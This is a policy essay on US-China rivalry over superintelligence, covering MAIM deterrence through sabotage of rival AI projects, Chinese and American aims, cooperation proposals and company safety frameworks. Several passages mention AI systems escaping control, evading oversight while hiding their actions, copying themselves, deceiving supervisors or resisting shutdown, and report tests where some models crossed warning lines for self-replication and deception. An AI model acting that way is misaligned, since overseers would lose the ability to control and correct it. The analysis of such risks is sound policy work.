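Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival bids for superintelligence to lead to threats. They think a voluntary halt would fail because armies want the abilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of secret work. They think an American crash programme would also fail, because China would have good reason to stop it before it succeeded, a point Katzke and Futerman also make. In the early 1960s the roles were reversed, and American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

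Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A government would begin with espionage against a rival's AI project and move on to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model's training data. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply with cyberweapons, then bomb the site, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Since each side expects this, neither tries to seize a monopoly. They think MAIM already roughly describes the current situation because large AI projects are so easy to sabotage.

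They also want the two governments to make it more stable by telling each other how they would escalate, putting data centres far from cities and leaving them unfortified. Inspections could show which sites run only ordinary services.

Critics doubt that a government would know when to strike. Hendrycks proposes a red line at fully automated AI research, with thousands of AIs designing their successors. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that this line leaves almost no time to react and that developers can approach it in steps too small to justify an attack. Inspections would help, but MIRI finds the reasoning circular because the threat of attack is supposed to win access for inspectors, while a government needs inspectors to know when to attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that most projections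 allow months or years between automated research and superintelligence. It adds that vague red lines can also deter, since no rival has tested how large a cyberattack on the American power grid would bring a nuclear response.

Sabotage may also only delay a project. Developers can restart training from a saved copy, and MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have hit. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its programme as by having it destroyed, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a determined rival, who would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose less dangerous methods. MIRI thinks a threat strong enough to work would have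 to extend beyond AI, which would make the risk of war much higher.

The projects' security must also be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to get in, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out. The blogger thezvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, stresses that each side must take superintelligence seriously and believe that the other would escalate. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly judged that nobody would go far enough to stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to catch up, because their agencies' job already includes spying on rivals and preparing cyberattacks.

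Delaney estimates the chance that the United States would back down under Chinese attack, assuming it is in the lead. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect a sole American superintelligence to disempower it. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American development by at least six months, and if they did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The combined chance is about 25 per cent. These figures are one analyst's guesses, but they show how many conditions must hold for the United States to back down.

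Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation" because governments that fear sabotage have a reason to accept inspections. On this view, the shared goal could eventually produce an agreement, but only after a period of threats that could start a war. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of such threats.

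### What if nobody controls the winner's system?

The obvious objection is that a country gains nothing by building a superintelligence it can't control. Supporters of racing have several answers.

Some, including Aschenbrenner and Anthropic, think a lead is the best protection against losing control of AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe another argument, that alignment research may depend on progress at the frontier, because results from weak models often don't carry over to strong ones and because advanced AI could do some of the research itself. If so, a pause would delay both the danger and the research needed to prevent it. Rendall and colleagues objected to Aschenbrenner's view on the grounds that a leader might not use its advantage for safety. In 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team it had set up to build an automated alignment researcher.

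Others accept the risk because they consider defeat just as bad. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials could tolerate a more than ten per cent chance of losing control. By contrast, they note, the Manhattan Project physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They regard taking the larger risk as global Russian roulette, but think that without coordination each government will decide according to its own estimate of the danger.

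Another possible reply is that American restraint doesn't remove the danger if China continues. This is a good argument against stopping alone, but not against a verified agreement to stop together.

Even if both governments regarded a two-sided race as the worst outcome, they might not agree to end it. They could end up in a game of Chicken, in which each still hopes to race alone and tries to make the other back down. According to Jervis, one tactic that works in this game is pretending not to understand the situation. A government that feared losing control of superintelligence would then have a reason to hide its fear, because admitting it would show its rival that it was likely to give way.

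## The case that the goal is not shared or does not matter

The arguments so far assume that the United States and China both want superintelligence. Some analysts doubt this, and others think it matters little for diplomacy. People often make both points at once because both favour calmer talk about AI, but they are separate claims. Evidence of an enormous Chinese budget for superintelligence could show that the state is racing to build it, but governments still might not need a common view of superintelligence before they can cooperate.

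### An American story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of advanced AI, argues in his book chapter "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2026) that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). Writing in The Wire China, he and the independent researcher Kristy Loke accept that rivalry between the two countries over AI is inevitable for now, but they think the race to AGI is among American companies.

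Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, describes how the story spread. American alarm began in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman reportedly warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded it was a sales pitch. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". The day after President Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, who then ran the defence contractor Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win "the AI War".

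The story of a contest with China can be profitable for American companies and still be true, and Transformer acknowledges that some of the people who tell it believe it. Companies also draw opposite conclusions from it. Anthropic cites the contest as a reason to stop selling advanced chips to China, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world. The motives of American companies therefore can't settle whether the claim is true, so it has to rest on evidence about China.

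### The diffusion argument

In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI. They reported that China's leaders had not made AGI a national target and that most of the country's influential policy advisers doubted it was imminent. The government has made no concerted move to centralise the country's computing power, which, according to Transformer, is necessary for any serious state-led attempt to build AGI.

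On this view, China mainly wants to spread AI through its economy. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers see AI as a general-purpose technology for improving factories, health care and government services. He said Chinese companies were competing to make models cheaper to run, attract more users, and put models into robots and cars.

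Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* adds that, to favour Chinese chipmakers, Beijing limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chips even after Washington agreed to sell them. A government desperate to build superintelligence first would probably have taken the chips, though one preparing for a longer race might have limited imports too.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a historical case for diffusion in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that technologies such as electricity shift the balance of power over decades, and that the countries that gain most are the ones that spread them through many industries, which may not be the countries that pioneered them. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States gained more ground because it used machine tools in one industry after another and trained large numbers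 of ordinary engineers to work with them.

If AI resembles electricity, the first country to build a better model gets only a temporary advantage, so it has less reason to break an agreement to get there first.

It is much less clear that China is good at diffusion. Ding has argued that China is worse at spreading new technologies than at inventing them, and CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* notes that surveys comparing AI adoption in the two countries contradict each other. These doubts don't refute the claim about what Beijing wants, but they do mean that Beijing might become disappointed with its current strategy.

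### How the story could come true

If China isn't racing, talk of a shared race does harm because it may persuade China to start. The best example is the chip controls, which the Biden administration adopted partly because it feared that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. According to Chan, the controls and earlier restrictions on Huawei pushed Beijing into a "Manhattan Project-like" drive to make its own chips. Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese chips made up nearly 41 per cent of it. The drive is for chips, not superintelligence, but if China can make enough advanced chips, it could later build huge training clusters without Washington's permission.

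Talk of a race can also weaken the people in China who want more caution. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan, which begins by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

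*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how arms-race language has encouraged American politicians to give up domestic safeguards. It cites a Senate hearing at which a leading Republican and a leading Democrat both spoke of beating China, while Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". According to an article in Lawfare, giving up safeguards may not even give the United States a lead, because rivals quickly copy advances in AI, so racing ahead often speeds them up.

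Officials who accept this argument should describe China's aims more precisely and stop saying that the two countries are racing to build superintelligence. Restraint should also seem less risky to them, because if China isn't trying to build superintelligence, stricter American rules are less likely to let it get there first. Congress can also regulate a race between American companies without China's agreement. However, the argument makes a deal in which both countries hold back less likely, since China can't offer to give up a project it doesn't have.

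### Company aims can become state aims

The Chinese government's priorities may reflect what it can do more than what it wants. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less money. If the government is staying out of a race to superintelligence because it would lose, it may join once it has the chips.

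The United States shows how quickly a company's aim can become a government's. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, senior officials in the Biden administration grew more concerned with AGI. Two years later, a commission set up by Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. A government can back away from such an aim just as quickly. Under Trump, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and the administration loosened the chip controls. Rendall and colleagues take the loosening as a sign that Washington hasn't consistently raced either.

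Much the same could happen in Beijing. The heads of several Chinese AI companies already say they are pursuing AGI. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, discussed the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", as jacquesthibs reports. The article warned that AI could threaten human survival. But officials who find an intelligence explosion plausible could conclude, like Aschenbrenner, that their own country had better get there first.

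Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, says that "we need to make CHINA properly scared". Trying to alarm the Chinese government into caution could backfire, because officials must believe that somebody can build superintelligence before they will fear it, and belief in its power is also the main reason to want it. It is hard to predict whether the fear or the desire would be stronger. A warning that explained why nobody can yet control such a system would presumably be safer than one that focused on its military uses.

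Evidence about Beijing's aims can go out of date within a year or two. Peaceful aims also don't remove the danger, because a Chinese company could lose control of a powerful system even if its government wanted AI only for use in factories.

The claim that China isn't racing also suits some of the people who make it. Tsinghua CISS, the Beijing research centre where Xiao works, has published an essay that calls the race narrative "deeply misleading". The essay may well be right, but China has an interest in Americans believing it, because they would then have less reason to support chip controls.

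### Cooperation without superintelligence

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, don't ask the two governments to agree about superintelligence at all. They wrote for Brookings in July, two months after Trump and Xi had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. They recommend starting with a short list of risks:

- AI that helps people carry out cyberattacks
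- AI that makes it easier to create or use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons
- unreliable AI, for instance a model whose defective code or mistaken advice causes a catastrophe in critical infrastructure

An official who thinks superintelligence is science fiction can still worry about all of these. Technical experts from government agencies would meet regularly to compare how they test models before release and how they reduce the risks they find. They might also agree to contact each other between meetings about anything urgent. Neither side's precautions would depend on the other's, which is Sheehan's idea of safety "in parallel".

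MacCarthy and Schonander reject two plans more ambitious than their own. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo doesn't expect arms control, but thinks the governments could set up a crisis mechanism with red lines on matters such as cyber operations and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander think red lines might follow once the two sides have built some trust, but that for now the dialogue shouldn't aim for a treaty "or even shared norms".

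They would also keep export controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models off the agenda. If American negotiators pressed China to restrict its open-source models, for example, Beijing would see this as a covert attempt to make its companies less competitive.

They cite as a precedent the 2024 statement in which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and say that each government already favoured the policy for its own reasons and negotiated only when and how to announce it. This shows that two governments can take the same position without sharing a theory of AI. But neither had to give anything up, which shows the limits of the method.

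### If institutions set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give another reason to pay less attention to superintelligence. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think society will change only as fast as people and organisations do. For instance, AI might find promising drugs much faster, but they would still need years of clinical trials. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet.

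Kapoor and colleagues oppose what they call technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence will sweep such obstacles aside. They observe that many AI chief executives hold this belief, as do some of the industry's strongest critics. They don't want to preserve every existing institution either. They prioritize resilience because they expect highly capable models, aligned or not, to remain widely available.

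If they are right, a few months' lead in AI wouldn't quickly become a military or economic lead, and each government would have less to fear from the other's progress. The two could also cooperate on defences, such as repairing vulnerable software, without settling who is ahead or whether superintelligence is coming.

This reasoning is more convincing about AI's economic effects than about loss of control. A hospital has to decide to adopt an AI system, but a system that has escaped onto the internet doesn't need anyone to adopt it. Much therefore depends on whether AI can soon automate the research that improves it. In the group's first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written. The group takes recursive self-improvement seriously enough to plan to repeat the tests regularly with better models.

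### What superintelligence would do to the talks, and what narrow talks leave out

A dialogue of the kind MacCarthy and Schonander propose could fail if it took up superintelligence. A limit on building superintelligence would probably involve computing power, so the negotiators would soon be arguing about chips. That would revive Chinese suspicions about the motives behind American safety talk, and American officials would demand inspections. Since officials within each government disagree about whether superintelligence is possible soon, the negotiators might also spend years on that question while hackers and terrorists used existing models. If this argument is right, governments should start with the dangers they already agree on and leave superintelligence for later, or for separate talks.

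However, MacCarthy and Schonander don't include loss of control in their suggested list of risks. The talks they propose would cover alignment and ways of keeping models within safe environments, so engineers might learn something that helps with it. But their reliability category covers systems that do their jobs badly, and a system that escapes human control might do its job very well while hiding what else it was doing.

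A parallel exchange also gives neither government a new reason to stop. If a shared test showed that a new American model could evade oversight, the developer might still release it for fear of a competitor. To remove that pressure, each side would have to promise to hold back as long as the other did, but MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep conditional promises out of the dialogue.

Defenders of modest talks could reply that ambitious talks that collapse do even less to prevent loss of control, and that modest ones may build the trust needed to agree on red lines later. This reply is good if there is plenty of time, but much weaker if AGI arrives within a decade, as many of the experts cited by Rendall and colleagues now expect, and superintelligence soon follows.

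The two governments could discuss loss of control over AI without mentioning superintelligence. Their experts could compare tests for whether a model copies itself, deceives its supervisors or resists being shut down. They can study all of these in existing systems, so nobody would have to accept a forecast about AI. The governments would still have to decide what to do when a model failed a test.

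## Do firms and governments in both countries seek superintelligence?

Four leading American AI developers and one leading Chinese developer have said they are trying to build superintelligence. Most of the others say their goal is AGI. Neither government has announced a programme to build superintelligence, although President Trump now uses the word "superintelligence" to mean AI in general.

### American companies

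OpenAI's 2018 charter was about AGI. In January 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in the blog post *Reflections* that the company was starting to aim beyond AGI, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". In June 2025 he called OpenAI a superintelligence research company "before anything else". Its former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had already co-founded a rival, Safe Superintelligence, which announced in June 2024 that it had "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence".

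Meta and Microsoft use "superintelligence" for something that sounds less threatening. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that Meta wanted to give everyone a personal superintelligence to help them pursue their own goals. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced a team to build "humanist superintelligence", which would stay within limits and serve people. One of his examples was a system with expert abilities in medical diagnosis. Like AlphaGo, a system that could do little else would not be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

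Google DeepMind more often describes its goal as AGI. When it released Genie 3, a model that generates virtual worlds, in August 2025, it called such models a stepping stone on "the path to AGI". Its researchers also study what might come after AGI, as Genewein and colleagues did, but a research paper is not a statement of the company's goals. When Elon Musk launched xAI in July 2023, he said it would build a "good AGI" to understand the universe.

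Anthropic avoids both terms. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote instead about "powerful AI" in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He described it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, with millions of copies that could work at 10 to 100 times human speed, like "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Genewein and colleagues compare a superintelligence with similar large groups of experts, so the words a company chooses are an imperfect guide to what it is building.

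### Chinese companies

Of China's five best-known developers, only Alibaba has clearly declared superintelligence its aim. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that "our destination is AGI". Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, also spoke of AGI as his company's aim that year. Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai outside China, says its purpose is to advance AGI for the benefit of humanity. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, started a research programme called Seed Edge in January 2025 to work on long-term questions about AGI.

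These Chinese companies may also mean something more modest by AGI than many Americans do. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology specialist at the Asia Society, spoke to people from Chinese laboratories at a July 2026 conference in Shanghai. He says in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written with Triolo and other colleagues, that they define AGI as "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. This supports jacquesthibs' impression that Chinese companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

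The difference may not last, since a company that built AGI might well go on to build superintelligence even if it had never announced that goal.

Most companies also have a commercial reason to talk about AGI. DeepSeek is an exception because, according to Graylin, it has no conventional business model. Investors value it as a national champion and expect the government to support it. DeepSeek's talk of AGI is therefore harder to explain as advertising to customers, though it could still help attract staff and official support.

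### Alibaba's roadmap

Alibaba is best known for online shopping, but it also owns China's largest cloud-computing business and develops the Qwen family of AI models. On 24 September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, gave a speech called "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence" at the company's annual technology conference in Hangzhou. Afra, in *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, considers the speech the first time a major Chinese technology company seriously promoted superintelligence.

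Wu said that AGI now appeared inevitable and would be only the beginning. AI would go on to become superintelligence, "capable of self-iteration and continuous evolution". He described three stages:

1. **Learning from humans.** Models trained on the internet's store of text learn to hold conversations, understand what people want and reason through several steps.
2. **Assisting humans.** AI learns to use tools and write software, so it can break a complex goal into parts and carry them out in the digital and physical worlds.
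3. **Surpassing humans.** AI learns directly from raw data about the world and improves itself.

The third stage needs two breakthroughs. The first is access to the underlying data about the physical world, which AI now gets mostly through summaries that people have written. In Wu's example, a car company plans next year's model from customer surveys and internal discussions, but a superintelligence with access to all the underlying data could design a far better car. The second is self-learning, in which AI builds the infrastructure for its own retraining and upgrades its own architecture. Wu expected early forms of superintelligence to emerge from millions of small improvements of this kind.

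He predicted that superintelligence would cure diseases, help with climate change and perhaps make interstellar travel possible. He described a system that redesigns itself but didn't discuss the risk of losing control of it.

Wu also said that Alibaba was investing 380 billion yuan, or about $53 billion, over three years in the computing infrastructure for this future. An editor's introduction to Afra's essay in the newsletter ChinaTalk describes the announcement as a "reiteration", so Alibaba had already decided to spend the money before Wu presented it as part of a roadmap to superintelligence.

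### Conviction or sales pitch?

Afra thinks that Wu believes what he said. Wu rarely speaks in public, and Chinese technology executives usually talk about practical uses of AI. They have also had reason to be careful since 2020, when Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, criticised China's financial regulators and the authorities then stopped the stock-market listing of Alibaba's affiliate Ant. According to Afra, large companies avoided grand visions of the future for years afterwards. Wu's speech suggests that they now feel freer to offer them, but the authorities can tolerate a speech without supporting its goal.

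ChinaTalk's editor also found Wu sincere, but thought money better explained the change. Alibaba's share price rose on the growth of its cloud business and the investment plan, and investors around the world were rewarding companies that spent heavily on AI. The speech contains a good deal of salesmanship. Wu compared tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, to electricity, and presented Alibaba Cloud as one of the few companies able to supply them at scale. Customers who believe superintelligence is coming have a reason to buy from a company that is preparing for it.

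The speech attracted attention in the United States too. NBC News interviewed the policy researcher Helen Toner for a report that CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) describes as a challenge to the common view that China cares only about practical applications. The speech suggests that at least one Chinese company is interested in superintelligence, but it is much weaker evidence about the rest of the industry. Afra spent five weeks among Chinese start-ups that summer and found that AI seemed to be "everywhere, but also nowhere seriously".

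Alibaba's conduct since then fits both explanations. According to *Alibaba forges Token Foundry as it hammers AI ambitions into shape* (Chen, 2026), the company created a unit called Token Foundry in June 2026, which put Wu at the centre of its AI strategy. Later that month its chairman, Joe Tsai, said the company was investing across the whole AI industry instead of betting on one part of it (Ye, 2026, *‘We’re all in’*). Investing that broadly is a sensible way to make money from AI even if superintelligence never arrives.

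At the 2026 conference in September, Wu talked mostly about "machine thinking". He estimated that machines do less than 3 per cent of the world's thinking and predicted that they would eventually do 1,000 times as much as people. Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026) emphasises thinking as a commodity that a company can supply on a large scale, and the models, chips and cloud services needed to supply it.

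Superintelligence was still part of Alibaba's plan. 李 (2026) reported in *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* that Wu regards recursive self-improvement as the path to it. Alibaba was already training Qwen 4 and planned to expand later versions to between 5 and 10 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to move "toward ASI".

Alibaba also described an experiment in which its Qwen3.8-Max model worked to improve itself. For more than a month, the model designed experiments, prepared training data and diagnosed its own weaknesses without human participation, completing 33 rounds. According to the company's announcement, reprinted by LiveNews.co.nz as *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026), the model's score on a widely used index of AI ability rose from 40 to 45, though some of this gain came from other training techniques. In another test, the model worked for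 over 60 hours on part of a computer chip and reduced its area by 42 per cent.

This is better evidence of ambition than a speech, because Alibaba is now working on the third stage of Wu's roadmap. It doesn't show what Wu believes, since a model that can improve itself and design chips would also be very useful to a cloud company. His motives hardly affect the risk of an accident, but they matter more for diplomacy, because an executive who promotes superintelligence mainly to sell computing power is unlikely to ask the government to limit it.

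### Washington's new word

Trump's order of 29 September renamed AI "Super Intelligence", which makes the American government's ambition easier to misread. His reasons seem to have been at least partly political. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) quotes a Politico report that he wanted to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development".

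The order requires federal agencies to use "super intelligence" and "SI" on their websites and in letters, reports and policy documents. It doesn't change existing regulations or contracts. In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey describes the immediate change as linguistic, since the new term covers the same systems as the old one. An agency that starts an "SI programme" to process benefit claims complies with the order even if nobody there is trying to surpass human intelligence.

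Five days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", which is a coordinating task force rather than a project to build something. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other members as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, and are supposed to consult companies, consumers and religious organisations, among others. Trump wants them to ensure that America leads the world in AI. He hadn't said what powers the group would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

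Other policy documents show that the US government strongly wants to lead in AI. A July 2025 order, excerpted in George Mason University's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320* (2025), says that the country must lead in "general-purpose and frontier AI capabilities". The order also aims to get other countries to adopt American technology. A government could support superintelligence as part of such a policy without naming it, but the order's main purpose is to promote exports.

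The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, is closer to a state AI programme. The order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, says that America is in a race for global dominance in AI and compares the mission to the Manhattan Project. CIO Dive reported that the Energy Department would build a platform that combines supercomputers, AI models and federal scientific data to help researchers carry out experiments. The mission's stated purpose is to speed up science. The supercomputers could also help to train more general systems, but the mission isn't a plan to build superintelligence.

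Washington mostly leaves frontier development to companies. A June 2026 White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, credits the country's lead to its AI industry and to the government's refusal to burden that industry with regulation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance again preferred cooperation with AI companies to regulation when the White House presented the renaming order alongside a voluntary agreement with them. The government therefore helps several companies that are seeking superintelligence, even though it hasn't adopted their goal. A Chinese official who worries about the result may not find that distinction very reassuring.

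### Beijing's plans

China's main AI policy, the AI Plus plan of August 2025, focuses on putting AI to use. The State Council, China's cabinet, wants AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The plan covers science, industry, consumer products, public services, government and international cooperation. Sheehan, quoted by Afra, observes that the plan doesn't cite AGI as the driver of these changes and pays relatively little attention to frontier AI.

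The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 has a similar emphasis. The Communist Party's proposals for it, published in October 2025, called for China to seize the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications. China could reach this competitive goal with models somewhat worse than the best American ones if its factories and hospitals used AI better than American ones did.

Chinese leaders have shown some interest in more general systems. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body after its standing committee, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", so English translations can make the statement sound more or less ambitious than the Politburo intended. Under either translation, calling for attention is a much weaker commitment than funding a programme.

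Xi Jinping put openness at the centre of China's AI policy in his speech at the Shanghai conference in July 2026. Kristy Loke, writing with Graylin and colleagues, argues that he was implicitly rejecting the idea that a lead of a few months at the frontier is decisive. She helped make the earlier argument that China isn't racing to AGI, so her reading isn't independent support for it. The policy is still relevant, because a government that expected to dominate the world with its best models would have little reason to let companies give them away.

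That policy may be changing. Graylin cites reports by Reuters and the *Financial Times* that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models, but laboratory leaders told him that they faced no pressure to stop releasing their models openly. DeepSeek, whose stated goal is AGI, is now partly state-owned, according to Graylin. However, Chinese governments buy shares in start-ups for many reasons besides pursuing AGI, including jobs and local tax revenue.

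### Who could act on the ambition

A company's aim matters less if the company lacks the means to pursue it. The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the gap had averaged seven months since 2023.

More recent scores also show the United States ahead, though they are hard to compare. In September, Alibaba reported that Qwen3.8-Max scored 45 on an index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. 李 wrote that this put the model in the same top group as the strongest Claude and GPT models and ahead of every Chinese rival. In November, Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 a 65. But it had released a new version of the index in October, so the 20-point difference may partly reflect changes in the tests.

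Even a gap of several months could matter a great deal if Hendrycks and colleagues are right that automated research would turn a small lead into a large one.

The gap in computing power is probably more important. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the large AI clusters it tracked, and China 15 per cent. Those figures are from early 2025 and are based on where the machines are located, so China's share excludes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

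Spending since then suggests that the American advantage remains large. In October 2026, Fortune reported in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* that Amazon alone planned to spend about $220 billion that year, though not all of it on AI. Alibaba, China's biggest AI spender in 2025 according to ChinaTalk, promised about a quarter of that amount over three years. Wu has since said that Alibaba will invest more, and he wants its data centres to exceed 20 gigawatts of capacity by 2032.

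Chinese developers also have worse domestic chips. People in the industry told Graylin that Huawei's AI chips were about two generations behind the leading foreign ones, and engineers have to spend time adapting models to them. Huawei tries to compensate by linking as many as 8,192 chips into a single system. Alibaba expects to start mass-producing its Zhenwu V900 chip in early 2027, and it says the chip is three times as powerful as its predecessor.

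Graylin finds that Chinese laboratories still rely largely on Nvidia chips in other countries for their most advanced models. Their pursuit of superintelligence therefore depends partly on American policy, at least until China can make enough good chips itself. Graylin mentions projections given to Congress that Chinese manufacturers could match Nvidia's H200 in 2028.

### What would settle the question

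Companies in both countries want to build very general AI, but most of those that say they are pursuing superintelligence are American. Alibaba is the important Chinese exception. The evidence that either government seeks superintelligence is even weaker. Both governments want to lead in AI, and both support companies whose goals go much further than government plans.

This evidence can't rule out a secret project, but a large one would be hard to hide for long, as Katzke and Futerman argue. Three kinds of evidence would be more convincing than another speech.

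- **Budgets.** Either government could pay for training runs far larger than its scientists or public services need. In the United States, analysts would have to look at what the money buys, because agencies may now label any AI spending "SI".
- **Dedicated projects.** A state could bring researchers from competing companies into one organisation, give it a single technical goal and put it under military or intelligence control. Neither Trump's task force nor the partial state ownership of DeepSeek comes close to this.
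- **Allocation of chips.** A government that urgently wanted superintelligence would send its best chips to the laboratories most likely to build it, even if other industries had to wait.

How China allocates its AI chips may soon provide some evidence of whether it is racing to build superintelligence. Paul Triolo, Graylin's co-author, expects the government to work with Huawei, other chip designers and the manufacturer SMIC to allocate the country's growing production capacity. He thinks the first users of Huawei's largest new system will probably be Huawei, telecom operators, state-owned companies, and state-backed cloud services and laboratories. If so, China would be using its scarce chips largely in line with the AI Plus plan. If Beijing instead reserved most of them for one enormous training run at DeepSeek or Alibaba, the claim that China isn't racing would be very hard to defend.

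## Do the firms and governments that build it recognise the same dangers?

Companies and officials in both countries have acknowledged that people could lose control of advanced AI. American companies publish much more about this danger than Chinese companies do, but the Chinese government has acknowledged it more consistently than the US government has.

### What the companies publish

The leading American developers have each published a safety framework, in which the company lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, how it tests for them and what safeguards it will add if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Most of the listed abilities concern misuse, such as help with biological weapons, but some concern loss of control. In its 2025 version, OpenAI tracked whether a model could speed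 up AI research, and it listed models copying themselves and undermining safeguards as subjects for further study. These companies also usually publish test results when they release a major model.

Chinese developers have mostly made promises as a group. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed safety commitments drawn up by the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for weaknesses and be more open about their precautions. Companies from several countries had made similar promises in Seoul that May, but they also agreed to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable. The Chinese commitments have no such threshold, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has broken them.

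In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI published the closest Chinese counterpart to an American safety framework. It sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for risks that nobody should accept. The laboratory then tested leading models from several developers for seven kinds of risk, including deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. No model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and some reasoning models crossed it for self-replication or deception. American companies test for largely the same hazards, so researchers in the two countries seem to fear the same things. But the laboratory can't stop Alibaba or DeepSeek from releasing a model.

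The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against an uncontrolled race to superintelligence, graded eight developers on safety in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek got a D, and Alibaba got a D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

These grades don't suggest that companies that talk more about superintelligence also publish more about its risks. OpenAI does a good deal of both, but Anthropic, which avoids the word, came first. Alibaba, which has a roadmap to superintelligence, came last, and Meta, which also talks about superintelligence, was in the lower half.

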